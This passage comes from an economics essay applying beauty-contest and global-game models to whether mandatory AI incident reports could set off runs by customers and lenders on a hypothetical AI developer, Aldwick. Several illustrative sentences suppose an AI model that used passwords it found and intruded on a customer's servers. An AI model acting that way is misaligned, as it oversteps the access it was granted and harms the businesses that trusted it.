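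Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, give the average weights from the later rounds, including those from a further treatment with r = 0.75. They are restated here as weights on the shared hint:

| Coordination weight r | Weight its accuracy justifies | Weight people gave it | Weight from one step of reasoning about others | Weight in equilibrium |
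|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

People overweighted the shared hint, and did so more as r rose, as Morris and Shin predicted, but much less than in equilibrium. At r = 0.75, the weight they gave it was about halfway between the honest weight and the equilibrium weight. Even when only matching their partner mattered, and both could have matched perfectly by repeating the shared hint, they still gave some weight to their private hint.

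The column for one step of reasoning comes from a theory in which people think about others only to a limited depth. A level-1 player forgets that the partner has also seen the shared hint and gives their best estimate of the hidden number. A level-2 player remembers this but assumes that the partner is at level 1. A level-3 player assumes that the partner is at level 2, and so on up to equilibrium. On average, participants reasoned at about level 2 when r was 0.75 and below level 2 when r was 0.25 or 0.5. Limited depth may not fully explain this, because when Cornand and Heinemann asked participants what they thought their partners believed, the answers suggested that people underestimate how much a shared hint reveals about someone else's beliefs.

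In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) also found a weaker reaction to public disclosures than theory predicts. They attribute it partly to limited reasoning and partly to people not paying attention.

### Why shallow reasoning limits the harm

A little algebra shows why this matters for welfare. Go back to the 2002 measure, which counts only distance from the truth, and let w be the weight that people give the public signal. The expected loss is

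(1 − w)²/β + w²/α

The loss is lowest when w, the weight people give the public signal, equals the honest weight, α/(α + β), and it rises symmetrically on either side. At w = 0 the loss is the same as with no public signal, so by symmetry it returns to that level at twice the honest weight. Publishing therefore leads to a lower loss than not publishing as long as w is between zero and twice the honest weight.

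A level-2 reasoner multiplies the honest weight by 1 + rμ, where μ is again β/(α + β). Since r and μ are both below 1, the result can never reach double. At level 3 the multiplier is 1 + rμ + (rμ)², which can exceed 2. In equilibrium it is 1/(1 − rμ), which can be far larger. For Aldwick's customers with r = 0.75, the figures are:

| How customers reason | Weight on the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
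| No report | 0 | 25.0 |
| Level 1 | 0.10 | 22.5 |
| Level 2 | 0.17 | 23.6 |
| Level 3 | 0.21 | 25.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0.31 | 33.3 |

Cornand and Heinemann prove that at level 2, every increase in the public signal's precision raises welfare, however imprecise the signal is at first. The same holds for any mixture of level-1 and level-2 people. At level 3, publishing the signal can be worse than withholding it only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the public one. At all of these levels, therefore, publishing a signal that is more precise than private ones is no worse than withholding it. Svensson's condition already gave the same result for equilibrium.

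This result is less secure than it looks, because real groups mix people who reason differently. In the treatment with r = 0.75, about one participant in eight ignored their private signal. Cornand and Heinemann simulated better public information in groups with the mixtures they had observed, and welfare always rose. But they attribute this mainly to the many people whose weights fell outside the range between level 1 and equilibrium. When they removed those people, better public information lowered welfare for some values of r above 0.75 if private signals were more than twenty times as precise as the public one. They also warn that a few sophisticated players can be enough to cause harm if everyone else reasons at least at level 1. Aldwick's lenders are professionals and may reason further than students do.

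The experiment is also hard to apply to rough reports, because both hints in it were equally accurate. Cornand and Heinemann describe a later experiment by Baeriswyl and Cornand in which one hint was less accurate than the other. People gave the less accurate hint too much weight even when they were only estimating the hidden number. When that hint was the shared one, this mistake made them rely on it more, while shallow reasoning made them rely on it less. In one treatment the two effects cancelled out, and people behaved much as the equilibrium predicts. A hasty incident report is a less accurate shared hint, so the figure for level 2 may be too optimistic for Aldwick.

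Shallow reasoning can also reverse the advice about private information. In the 2002 model, more precise private signals always help. In Woodford's variant, where agreement is valuable, level-2 people already rely too much on their own information, and they rely on it even more when it improves. Cornand and Heinemann find that this can lower welfare when r is above 0.6 and private signals are less than three times as precise as the public one. Aldwick's customers are outside that range because their tests are nine times as precise as the report.

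Cornand and Heinemann allow one exception to their case for publishing, based on a 2011 model by Jonathan James and Phillip Lawler. In that model the government can do for people exactly what they would otherwise do for themselves, so it should act on its own information and keep it secret, leaving people to act on theirs. If it publishes, people rely more on the announcement and less on their private signals, and their private information then has too little influence on the combined response. Secrecy is therefore better in equilibrium and at level 2, while at level 1 publishing makes no difference. The exception would apply to a regulator that could adjust each customer's use of Aldwick's model, but not to one that can only order Aldwick to restrict the model for everyone. Such an order can't set how much of the hospital software company's product should depend on Aldwick.

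## Public information when the choice is to stay or leave

In the 2002 model, people adjust a number by degrees, and bad choices don't cause a collapse. A lender whose loan to Aldwick comes up for renewal must either renew or refuse, and if enough lenders refuse, the company fails. The 2002 model therefore doesn't describe runs, and Szkup (2020), in *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change*, mentions the 2002 paper only as part of a closely related family of models. We can't use results such as Svensson's one-eighth rule to determine when a report would cause a run.

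Economists usually study that question with a global game, in which each person observes the fundamentals with a small private error and then chooses whether to stay or leave. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993. The version below comes from Morris and Shin's 2000 survey, *Global Games*.

### Why small private errors leave only one outcome

Anyone who leaves gets 0. Anyone who stays gets

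payoff from staying = θ − (share of the others who leave)

θ is now the share of departures at which staying stops being worthwhile. At θ = 0.6, staying is worthwhile as long as fewer than 60 per cent leave. If θ is above 1, staying is worthwhile whatever the others do, and if θ is below 0, it never is. If θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows it exactly, there are two equilibria, as at the bank with a hundred depositors: everyone stays or everyone leaves.

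Suppose instead that person i sees only x_i = θ + ε_i, where the error is normal with standard deviation σ, and that nobody has any public information. People might follow a cutoff strategy, staying if their signal is above some number k and leaving if it is below. Someone whose signal is exactly k expects θ to be k. They can't tell whether their signal is high or low compared with other people's, so they expect half of the others to be below k and leave. Staying is worth k − ½ to them. At an equilibrium cutoff they must be indifferent between staying and leaving, so k = ½.

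An example with σ = 0.1 shows why no other equilibrium survives. People with signals below 0 leave, because they expect to lose by staying even if nobody else goes. Everyone can work this out, so people with signals below about 0.15 leave too, because they would expect to lose by staying even if everyone with a signal above 0 stayed. Repeating the step raises the bound to 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36, and eventually to ½. The same reasoning applied from the top, where people with signals above 1 always stay, lowers the upper bound to ½.

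The answer is the same however small σ is, provided it isn't zero. People who know θ almost perfectly still don't know where their estimates rank among everyone else's, and that doubt is enough to remove the second equilibrium. Morris and Shin show that people can reach the same decision without going through all the steps, by estimating θ, assuming that the share of leavers is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and doing whatever is best on that assumption.

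The only equilibrium can still be a bad one. At θ = 0.4 most people leave, although each would have gained 0.4 if all had stayed. In a two-person version, Morris and Shin find that whether talking can prevent this depends on whether someone who plans to leave still cares what the other does. If that person doesn't care, both can honestly share what they know and stay whenever staying together is worthwhile. But a lender that plans to call in its loan to Aldwick would like the other lenders to stay, so that there is cash to repay it. It would tell them that all was well whatever it knew, so they have no reason to believe it.

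### Adding a public report

Now let everyone also see a report, y, with a normal error of standard deviation τ. In the earlier notation, the report's precision is α = 1/τ² and that of each private signal is β = 1/σ². A person's best estimate of θ is the usual precision-weighted average:

E_i = (σ²y + τ²x_i) / (σ² + τ²)

The cutoff k now applies to this estimate. Consider someone whose estimate is exactly k, and suppose that k is above y. Their own tests must have come out better than the report, and they know that the others have read the same report. They therefore expect the others' estimates to be closer to y than their own, which puts more than half of them below k. The share they expect to leave is Φ(√γ(k − y)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and

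γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

The person at the cutoff is indifferent when

k = Φ(√γ(k − y))

If γ is close to zero, the right-hand side is about one half and so is the cutoff. As γ grows, the right-hand side becomes an S-shaped curve in k, which is steepest at k = y, where its slope is √(γ/2π). The left-hand side is a straight line with slope 1. If γ is 2π or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, and they cross once. If γ is greater than 2π, they cross three times when y is close to ½, and each crossing is an equilibrium.

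People's uncertainty about what others think had ruled out all but one equilibrium. A precise public signal reduces that uncertainty, so several equilibria become possible again. With σ = 1, this happens once τ falls below about 0.596. At τ = 0.5 and y = ½, the three equilibrium cutoffs are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, so people might leave only if their estimate is close to 0, or stay only if it is close to 1.

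The second factor in γ always lies between one half and one, so γ is roughly α²/β. If a report becomes twice as precise, private signals must become about four times as precise to keep γ the same. Improving both kinds of information at the same rate therefore raises γ towards the region with several equilibria.

### Aldwick's report as a stay-or-leave signal

Suppose Aldwick's 100-point scale runs from θ = 0 to θ = 1. A condition of 60 then means that a customer does better by staying as long as fewer than 60 per cent of customers leave. The report has a typical error of 15 points and the customers' tests have a typical error of 5 points, so γ is about 2.6 and there is one equilibrium.

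| Report | Customers leave if their tests are below | Share leaving if Aldwick's true condition is 60 | Share leaving if it is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2% | 98% |
| 40 | 70 | 97% | 100% |
| 45 | 60 | 53% | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 2% | 98% |
| 60 | 30 | 0% | 3% |

The hospital software company's tests put Aldwick's condition at 60, so without a report it would stay. After a report of 40, its best estimate falls only to 58, but it leaves because it now expects most of the others to go. If Aldwick's condition really is 60, nearly everyone reasons the same way, and the report causes a panic run. But a report of 60 prevents a run on a developer whose condition is 40, and in this game everyone gains when such a developer survives. Public news therefore causes or prevents runs depending on whether it looks bad or good.

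These two mistakes are equally likely here. At a condition of 60, a report starts a run only if it comes out below about 45, which happens about 15 per cent of the time with reports this rough. At a condition of 40, a report comes out high enough to prevent a run, also about 15 per cent of the time. The danger is concentrated among developers near the middle of the scale. At a condition of 80, a report has less than a one in a thousand chance of starting a run.

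More careful reporting has a mixed effect. If Aldwick cut the typical error to 10 points, large mistakes would be rarer, but γ would rise to about 14. Reports between about 43 and 57 would then allow several equilibria. After a report of 50, customers might either stay or leave almost regardless of their test results, and the model doesn't determine which.

These results depend on the assumption that a person who stays is worse off by the equivalent of 100 points if everyone else leaves. If the loss were only 30 points, a run would be possible only at conditions between 0 and 30, and the software company would stay whatever the others did.

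### The publicity multiplier

The publicity multiplier measures how many times more a public signal moves behaviour than its information alone would. We calculate it from how much a customer's own test result x_i must rise to make up for a slightly worse public report y. If only the information mattered, the customer's estimate E_i would have to stay constant, so x_i would have to rise by σ²/τ² for each point that y falls.

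The customer must also allow for what the others will do. At the symmetric point, where the report and the cutoff are both ½, write g = √(γ/2π) for the slope of the S-shaped curve. For small changes, the condition for indifference becomes

E_i = ½ + g(E_i − y)

If y falls by one point, E_i has to rise by g/(1 − g) points to keep the customer indifferent. Substituting the formula for E_i shows that x_i has to rise by (σ²/τ² + g)/(1 − g). Dividing this by σ²/τ² gives the multiplier:

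publicity multiplier = [1 + (τ²/σ²)g] / (1 − g)

As g approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the multiplier grows without limit. At g = 1, γ equals 2π, which is the edge of the region with several equilibria.

| Private error σ | Report's error τ | Rise in own tests needed on information alone | Rise needed in equilibrium | Publicity multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
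| 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 258 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 (Aldwick) | 0.11 | 2.1 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.9 |

The multiplier of 93 applies only to tiny changes in a report that starts at exactly ½. With the same errors, if the report falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the tests have to improve by about six times as much as the information alone would require, which is still a large overreaction.

A large multiplier doesn't always mean a large effect either. Morris and Shin write that the multiplier is small when private information is very accurate, but their formula implies the opposite. In the last row of the table, customers almost ignore the report, yet the multiplier is nearly 4. Szkup explains that as private signals become more exact, people respond more strongly to each other, which raises the multiplier, but they also give the report less weight. The second change is larger, so the report's total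 effect falls. The total effect, shown in the fourth column, is therefore a better guide to how dangerous a report is.

Szkup also proves that, in games of this kind with one equilibrium, people's beliefs about each other can enlarge the effect of a change but never reverse it. The same multiplier applies to news and to anything else that affects only people's reasons to stay or leave. If a rival made it cheaper to switch away from Aldwick, customers' expectations about each other would magnify the effect by the same factor as for a bad report.

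A report can also change whether people stay when it tells them almost nothing about θ. Morris and Shin let the errors in the report and in people's private signals shrink towards zero while keeping σ² equal to cτ⁴, where c is a constant below 4π. In the limit, people ignore the report when they estimate θ. But with c = 1 and a report of one third, they stay only if their estimate is above 0.565, compared with 0.5 without a report. (The survey's draft gives 0.7, which doesn't solve its own equation.) With c = 12, close to the upper bound of 4π, the cutoff is about 0.93. The cutoff rises because each person expects the others to have seen slightly worse signals than their own, and even a slight difference affects their choice when everyone's signals are so close together.

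Morris and Shin offer indirect evidence of a publicity effect outside their model. They cite Michael Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where the cost per viewer is unusually high. Chwe found that the companies paying this premium tend to sell things people want more when others have them, such as a type of computer or a brand of beer, rather than things like batteries. Viewers know that millions of others are watching, so the game is a good place to advertise such products. The study supports the idea that publicity has a value beyond the information it carries, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be in a run.

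### Good expectations and bad ones

The clearest application to disclosure concerns stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a fixed sum, usually one dollar. An issuer backs this promise with reserves, and fails if holders ask for more cash than it can raise by selling them. *Public information and stablecoin runs* (Ahmed, Aldasoro and Duley, 2024) models the holders' choice as a global game in which each holder knows the reserves' expected value and has a private signal of their true value.

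More precise public information about the reserves makes a run more likely if holders already expect the reserves to be poor, and less likely if they expect them to be good. Precise information brings holders' estimates closer together, so when those estimates are low, each holder becomes more confident that the others are worried too. Such information is also more likely to cause runs when leaving is easy. The month's work needed to change suppliers would therefore give Aldwick some protection that a stablecoin issuer lacks.

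Ahmed and colleagues also look at actual stablecoins. Dai stayed closer to a dollar after it added steadier backing, and Tether moved further from a dollar when people publicly questioned its reserves. These cases support the prediction that good news calms holders and bad news unsettles them. They are weaker evidence about transparency itself, because the perceived quality of the reserves changed along with the information about them.

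In a second version of the model, holders don't know how volatile the reserves are, so they think extreme values fairly likely. A small piece of bad news then has little effect, because holders expect things to return to normal and expect others to think so too. A large shock can start a run even if the reserves were high beforehand. If AI customers are similarly unsure how badly a model could behave, they might stay through a string of minor incidents and still leave in large numbers after one far outside their experience.

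Zhu (2026), in *Information Structures in Stablecoin Markets*, adds a single large holder who sometimes sells everything. The other holders see whether the large holder has sold before they decide whether to sell. A large sale leaves fewer reserves for them, so they sell at signals that would otherwise have led them to hold. As in the earlier model, precise public information reduces the risk of a run when expected reserves are high enough and raises it when they are low.

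An issuer in between could survive a typical day but not a large sale. For such an issuer, more precise public information makes a run less likely if the large holder stays and more likely if it sells. Aldwick could be in this position if one cloud company resold much of its output. A reassuring incident report might calm Aldwick's customers in normal times but make them more certain that Aldwick could not survive losing that reseller.

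Zhu's result about private information is harder to reconcile with the advice from the 2002 model, in which better private signals always help. In the stablecoin model, better private signals make runs more likely when expected reserves are high enough and less likely when reserves are expected to be low. The table for Aldwick shows why. A report of 60 lowers the cutoff to 30, but if customers' own tests became nearly perfect, they would give the report little weight and the cutoff would return to 50. Better tests would protect Aldwick against a misleadingly bad report but also remove the protection of a good one.

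Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, distinguish two changes in information quality. Making public information more precise relative to private information has the effect already described, which depends on whether public expectations are above or below a threshold near the point of failure. Making all information more precise in the same proportion has a further effect, which depends on what people stand to gain or lose. In a standard currency crisis, speculators earn more from a successful attack the weaker the currency is, but lose a fixed amount if the attack fails. Vaguer information makes very weak currencies seem more likely, so it encourages attacks. In a standard bank run, if the bank survives, people who waited earn more the stronger it is, so vaguer information encourages them to wait.

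Aldwick's customers partly resemble both groups. Like the depositors, they gain more from staying the better the developer's model is, if the developer survives. If it fails because its model is dangerous, those who stayed lose more the worse the danger was, so vague information gives them a reason to leave. The theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between a company that schedules hospital staff and one that lets the model control its servers.

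An incident report can fall on the good side of all these results, even though developers file one only when something has gone wrong. Its effect depends on what people believe after reading it, and rumours may already have led them to expect worse. A report that an intrusion lasted two days and affected one server is good news to customers who had feared that the model was loose in their own systems.

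### Panic runs and runs that the fundamentals justify

*Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) applies global games to Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank. In this version, the bank's long-term investment may fail, and each depositor has a slightly inaccurate private signal of its chance of success. A run happens if that chance is below a certain threshold, so one can calculate how likely runs are.

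Goldstein and Pauzner needed a new proof because withdrawals in a bank run are complements only until the bank runs out of money. After that, each additional person in the queue makes joining it less worthwhile, since the chance of being paid falls. They show that there is still a single equilibrium if the private errors are uniformly distributed.

Depositors run when conditions fall below Goldstein and Pauzner's threshold, and a second, lower threshold separates justified runs from panic runs. Below the lower threshold, the investment is so likely to fail that depositors would withdraw even if they knew that everyone else who could wait would do so. Between the two thresholds, depositors withdraw only because they expect others to, and Goldstein and Pauzner call these runs panic-based. In the simpler game for Aldwick, customers are right to leave if θ is below 0, and any run at a higher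 θ is a panic run. Without a report, panic runs happen when θ is between 0 and about 50.

This makes a panic hard to recognise from the outside. In this model, even panic runs hit weaker banks, because bad fundamentals lead each depositor to expect the others to run. If customers leave a developer after a poor report, and the developer later turns out to have had real problems, they may still have left only because they feared that others would. To rule that out, one would have to know what the developer would have been worth to them if everyone had stayed.

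A run can also be wasteful without being a panic. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a bank promises depositors who withdraw early more than its investment would fetch that day. If the investment's prospects are mediocre, a depositor may prefer this payment even when everyone else waits, although the depositors together would do better to keep the investment. The more the bank promises for early withdrawal, the more often both panics and runs of this kind occur. Similarly, in Morris and Shin's model of lenders with collateral, better collateral makes each loan safer if the borrower fails, but it also makes refusing to renew more attractive, so the borrower fails more often. The terms of Aldwick's loans could therefore matter as much as the wording of its incident reports.

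### When a price becomes the public signal

So far the public signal has come from a report that someone could withhold. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) shows that a market can produce a public signal without anyone publishing a report. In its model, people first trade an asset whose payoff depends on θ, using their private signals. Random changes in the asset's supply keep its price from revealing θ exactly. Everyone then sees the price and decides whether to join an attack, which, like a run on a bank or a developer, succeeds if enough people take part.

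The better people's private signals are, the more confidently they trade on them, and the more the price reveals. If the typical private error is σ, the typical error in the price is proportional to σ². In this game there is one equilibrium only if

σ ≤ √(2π) × (error of the public signal)²

Halving σ halves the left-hand side of the condition, but it also cuts the error in the price to a quarter, which divides the right-hand side by sixteen. As private signals improve, the condition must therefore eventually fail, and several equilibria return. In the basic global game, by contrast, accurate private signals left only one equilibrium.

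Several equilibria can also arise without a market. Angeletos and Werning find them when people see a rough public measure of how many others are attacking and the errors in people's private information are small enough. For AI developers, published rankings of how much customers use each model or news of senior researchers changing jobs could serve as that measure.

The price itself can become unstable if the asset's payoff depends on whether people stay. A low share price then leads customers and lenders to leave, which justifies the low price, and a high price can be self-fulfilling in the same way. This would apply to Anthropic once its shares were publicly traded. Its customers and lenders would then have a public signal even if an incident report were kept confidential. Investors who had tested its models or spoken to its customers would trade on what they knew, and everyone else would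 see the price fall without seeing the engineer's explanation.

The strength of this effect depends on how closely the asset is tied to what people are worried about. Angeletos and Werning show that if the asset's payoff reflects θ only imperfectly, so that some noise always remains in the price, very accurate private signals can restore a single equilibrium. Shares in a company that earns most of its money from other businesses would therefore be a weaker trigger for a run on its AI models than shares in a company that sells only AI models.

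## What changes when reports come more often

The fourth premise is that more frequent reports make the overreaction worse. A state could make reports more frequent in several ways, some of which could make a run less likely. If it widened the list of incidents that count, Aldwick would file more reports. If it shortened the deadline, Aldwick would file the same reports sooner, before its engineers had finished investigating. The state could also ask for reports on fixed dates, like companies' quarterly accounts or money market funds' daily figures, or only after a particular event.

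### More reports in total

Morris and Shin analyse a single public signal. They don't work out what happens as reports accumulate, but we can extend their welfare formula to that case. Take the earlier example with r = 0.75 and β = 16, and suppose that each report has precision 1, that the reports' errors are independent, and that everyone sees all the reports before acting. The average of n such reports has an error variance of 1/n, so n reports act as one signal of precision n. The expected loss, which is welfare with the sign reversed, is then

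(n + 1) / (n + 4)²

It is optimistic to assume that the reports' errors are independent. If Aldwick bases every report on the same flawed safety test, the flaw appears in all of them and averaging can't remove it. Suppose each report's error has a variance of 1, with ¼ from an error common to all the reports and ¾ from an error specific to that report. The average of n reports then has an error variance of ¼ + 3/(4n), which is a precision of 4n/(n + 3).

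| Number of reports | Loss if errors are independent | Total precision with a shared error | Loss with a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 1.6 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 2.3 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 2.9 | 0.082 |
| 16 | 0.0425 | 3.4 | 0.080 |
| No limit | 0 | 4 | 0.078 |

With independent errors, the first two reports lower welfare, later ones raise it, and the eighth returns it to its level without reports. With the shared error, the reports' total precision never exceeds 4. Welfare returns to its level without reports only at a precision of 8, so no number of reports is better than none.

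Overreaction keeps growing after the reports stop doing harm. The gap between the weight people give public information and the weight its accuracy justifies grows from 0.14 after one report to a maximum of 0.33 after eight independent ones. So the premise is literally true for the first eight reports, but from the third onwards the reports are accurate enough that people do better than with silence, even though they overreact. The pattern is similar with Aldwick's own figures (r = 0.75), where its customers do worse than with silence until the fifth independent report.

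Customers will make decisions before eight reports have arrived, though. Suppose reports arrive monthly, customers choose again each month, and neither θ nor their private information changes. If every month counts equally, the later gains don't make up for the early losses until the sixteenth report.

More reports also matter when the choice is to stay or leave. In the global game for Aldwick, several equilibria become possible when γ exceeds 2π, or about 6.3. With one report, γ was about 2.6, and a second independent report of the same quality raises it to about 11. If the two reports average between about 45 and 55, staying and leaving are then both equilibria, and the model can't determine which will occur. To restore a single equilibrium, customers would have to cut the typical error of their own tests from 5 points to less than 4.

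Lenders who can trade Aldwick's debt on an open market are in a better position. *The Social Value of Policy Signals* (Avdjiev, McGuire and Tarashev, 2012) models traders who all see the same market price and learn from it. In the model, a public signal can push prices away from fundamentals only if public information is much less precise than private information and there is little random trading. These conditions can't both hold, because when there is little random trading, the price itself gives everyone a lot of information. An official signal therefore always brings prices closer to fundamentals, even if it arrives late. This result covers only prices, so customers may still leave Aldwick even when its debt is priced correctly.

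### Earlier and rougher reports

Morris and Shin recognise that timely figures help people make decisions but warn that errors in provisional figures can have a disproportionate effect. They mention a debate in Japan over whether to publish preliminary figures for national output, and British earnings data whose flaws some blamed for needlessly tight credit in 1998. They credit Philip Lowe with their Australian example, the switch from monthly to quarterly trade figures. They give no data on whether markets became calmer after the switch.

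The extended formula shows when such a move makes sense. Suppose three monthly figures measure the same underlying trade balance, with independent errors, and the quarterly figure averages them. People know the same amount by the end of the quarter under either schedule, but with quarterly publication they have no figures to overreact to in the first two months.

| Precision of each monthly figure | Calendar | Loss in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
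|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Monthly | 0.078 | 0.0625 | 0.051 |
| 4 | Quarterly | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.051 |
| 8 | Monthly | 0.0625 | 0.0425 | 0.032 |
| 8 | Quarterly | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.032 |

Waiting is better than publishing monthly figures with a precision of 4, but worse than publishing ones with a precision of 8. The Australian precedent therefore supports delay only if the early figures are so imprecise that publishing them is worse than publishing nothing.

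Aldwick's hurried report is that rough if r is 0.75. But the 2002 model leaves out any harm people suffer while they wait for a report. If the hospital software company has given Aldwick's model access to its servers, the company needs to know today that the model has been using passwords it found, even if nobody can explain why until next month. Publishing a trade figure two months late does no comparable damage.

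### Surviving a scare

So far we have assumed that customers learn about Aldwick only from reports and their own tests, but they also learn from the fact that it is still in business. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, include this source of information in a global game that people play repeatedly. An organisation fails if the share of people who attack it, or in our case leave, reaches θ. The payoff from leaving is 1 − c if the organisation fails and −c if it survives, so people leave when they think the chance of failure is at least c. In each period they receive new private information and see whether the organisation has survived, but not how many others have left.

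If the organisation survives the first wave of departures, everyone learns that θ is above the level at which that wave would have been fatal, and everyone knows that the others have learned it too. Everyone then knows that the organisation will survive if they all stay, so there is always an equilibrium in which nobody leaves again. The larger the wave it survived, the higher θ must be, and the more new information is needed before another wave is possible. Angeletos and colleagues describe alternating phases of tranquillity, in which no wave can happen, and distress, in which one can happen but need not. θ may determine whether the organisation eventually fails, but it doesn't determine when the waves come.

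New public reports can end a quiet phase. Suppose c is ½, Aldwick's true condition is 60, and customers' tests have their usual error of 5 points. After a very rough first report of 50, any developer whose condition is below 50 would fail. Aldwick survives but loses about 2 per cent of its customers. A more careful report, with a typical error of 15 points, then replaces the first.

If the new report is above about 48, a second wave is impossible. If it is 45, customers may stay, or they may leave in a wave that would bring down any developer below about 74, including Aldwick. If Aldwick had not already survived one scare, a report of 45 would have made that wave certain.

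Angeletos and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. In every period after the first, sufficiently bad public news makes another attack possible, though never inevitable. After each failed attack, the news has to be worse than before to do so. More frequent reports therefore create more chances for a bad one, but each scare Aldwick survives makes it harder for the next to start a run.

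Survival reassures customers less if the organisation may have changed since. In an extension where θ changes and people can't observe the changes, people with very bad private signals may again leave whatever the others do. Aldwick's condition changes whenever it releases a new AI model, so surviving a scare in the spring is weak evidence about a model it releases in the autumn. News of how many customers left can also undo the reassurance. In another extension, people see rough signals of the size of past attacks, and a second attack can then immediately follow a failed one.

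Laboratory evidence fits the main predictions. *Coordination and learning in dynamic global games* (Shurchkov 2012) reports an experiment in which participants played a two-stage version of the game. They attacked less readily after a failed first attack, and more readily once they received new, more precise information. Their beliefs about what the others would do explained much of the change. *Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* (Shurchkov 2016) added an announcement by an outsider who had no information. When the theory allowed more than one equilibrium, the announcement still had a significant effect on the chance that an attack succeeded.

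### Fixed dates and alarms

Some kinds of report can prevent panic runs altogether if they come often enough. Basak and Zhou (2020), in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, study people who decide one after another whether to leave an organisation, without seeing earlier choices. At regular intervals, a public test reveals only whether the organisation is still viable, meaning it would survive if nobody else left.

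Suppose Aldwick's customers renew their contracts in twenty groups, each with 5 per cent of the customers, and such a test comes before each group decides. When the last group decides, its members know that Aldwick has withstood every departure so far. Aldwick can now fail only if it has less than 5 percentage points of strength left and enough of the last group leave. Basak and Zhou prove that if the groups are small enough, even the customer who would have been undecided finds survival likely enough to stay. The nineteenth group can work out that the twentieth will stay, so its members need to worry only about each other, and they stay too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier group, back to the first. In the only equilibrium in which people follow cutoffs, nobody leaves a viable organisation, however bad their private signal is.

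This is the strongest theoretical argument against the fourth premise, but it depends on what the reports contain. An incident report describes what a model did, not whether Aldwick could withstand the departures so far. The argument also requires people to decide in turn. If all of Aldwick's customers could leave on the same afternoon, there would be no time for a second test. Finally, the argument requires θ to stay fixed. He and Xiong model a firm whose loans also fall due at different times, but whose condition changes continually and publicly. Each lender fears that later lenders will refuse to renew if the firm weakens, and so refuses first, even while the firm is solvent. Runs can still occur in that model even though decisions are spread over time and the firm's condition is always public.

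Reports triggered by events raise a different problem, because people also draw conclusions when no report appears. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows how silence can stop a panic. In its simplest example, two lenders face a firm in one of three states. A bad firm fails and a good one survives whatever the lenders do, while a middling one fails if either lender leaves. A lender who leaves at once gets 1. One who never leaves gets 2 if the firm survives and nothing if it fails. One who waits and then leaves also gets 1, minus a delay cost c if the firm fails.

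If good firms are no more common than one in two, both lenders leaving at once is an equilibrium. Announcing at the start that the firm isn't bad may not help, since each lender can still leave for fear of the other. But suppose that a regulator promises to sound an alarm shortly afterwards if, and only if, failure has become inevitable. With p as the chance that the firm is good, a lender who waits and follows the alarm can expect at least

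2p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

This is more than 1 if c is less than p/(1 − p). If one firm in five is good, waiting is worthwhile as long as c, the cost of delay, is less than 0.25. Both lenders then wait, and if the firm is middling, no alarm sounds and both stay.

An incident law sets a much lower trigger. A developer has to report many events that it will easily survive, so lenders can't infer from a report that they should leave. When there is no report, they can infer only that the developer hasn't noticed a reportable incident. Silence would be as reassuring as in Basak and Zhou's model only if reports came promptly, took account of lenders' departures as well as the original trouble, and were made only when the developer could no longer survive.

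### Customers who stop testing

As we have seen, people pay for less research of their own when public information improves, so frequent reports could lead customers to stop testing. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, starts from a result by Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis. They let people in the 2002 model choose the precision of their private signals and pay a constant price c for each unit. In equilibrium, people choose

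β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

until this reaches zero, after which they buy nothing. With r = 0.75, each unit of public precision displaces four units of private precision. The table sets the price so that people buy a precision of 16 when there are no reports, and gives each independent report a precision of 1, as before.

| Number of reports | Precision people buy | Average squared distance from the truth | Total loss, including the cost of tests |
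|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.156 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.203 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |

The last column weights squared distance from the truth by a quarter, as people's payoffs do when r is 0.75. After four reports, people have stopped testing, and their average squared error is four times what it was with no reports. They are still better off, because they save more on tests than they lose in accuracy. They would need sixteen reports to be as accurate as they were with none.

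Colombo and Femminis conclude that public information always raises welfare when each additional unit of precision in private information costs the same, and Ui proves that this is the only case in which a gain is certain. If each additional unit costs more than the last, people cut back less on testing, so they save less, and the saving may not offset the harm from giving public information too much weight. For example, when costs rise with the cube of precision, public information can do harm if r is above two thirds. However, the beauty contest satisfies a condition that Ui reports from Colombo, Femminis and Alessandro Pavan. Under that condition, a report that would help people whose private information was fixed also helps people who choose how much to acquire.

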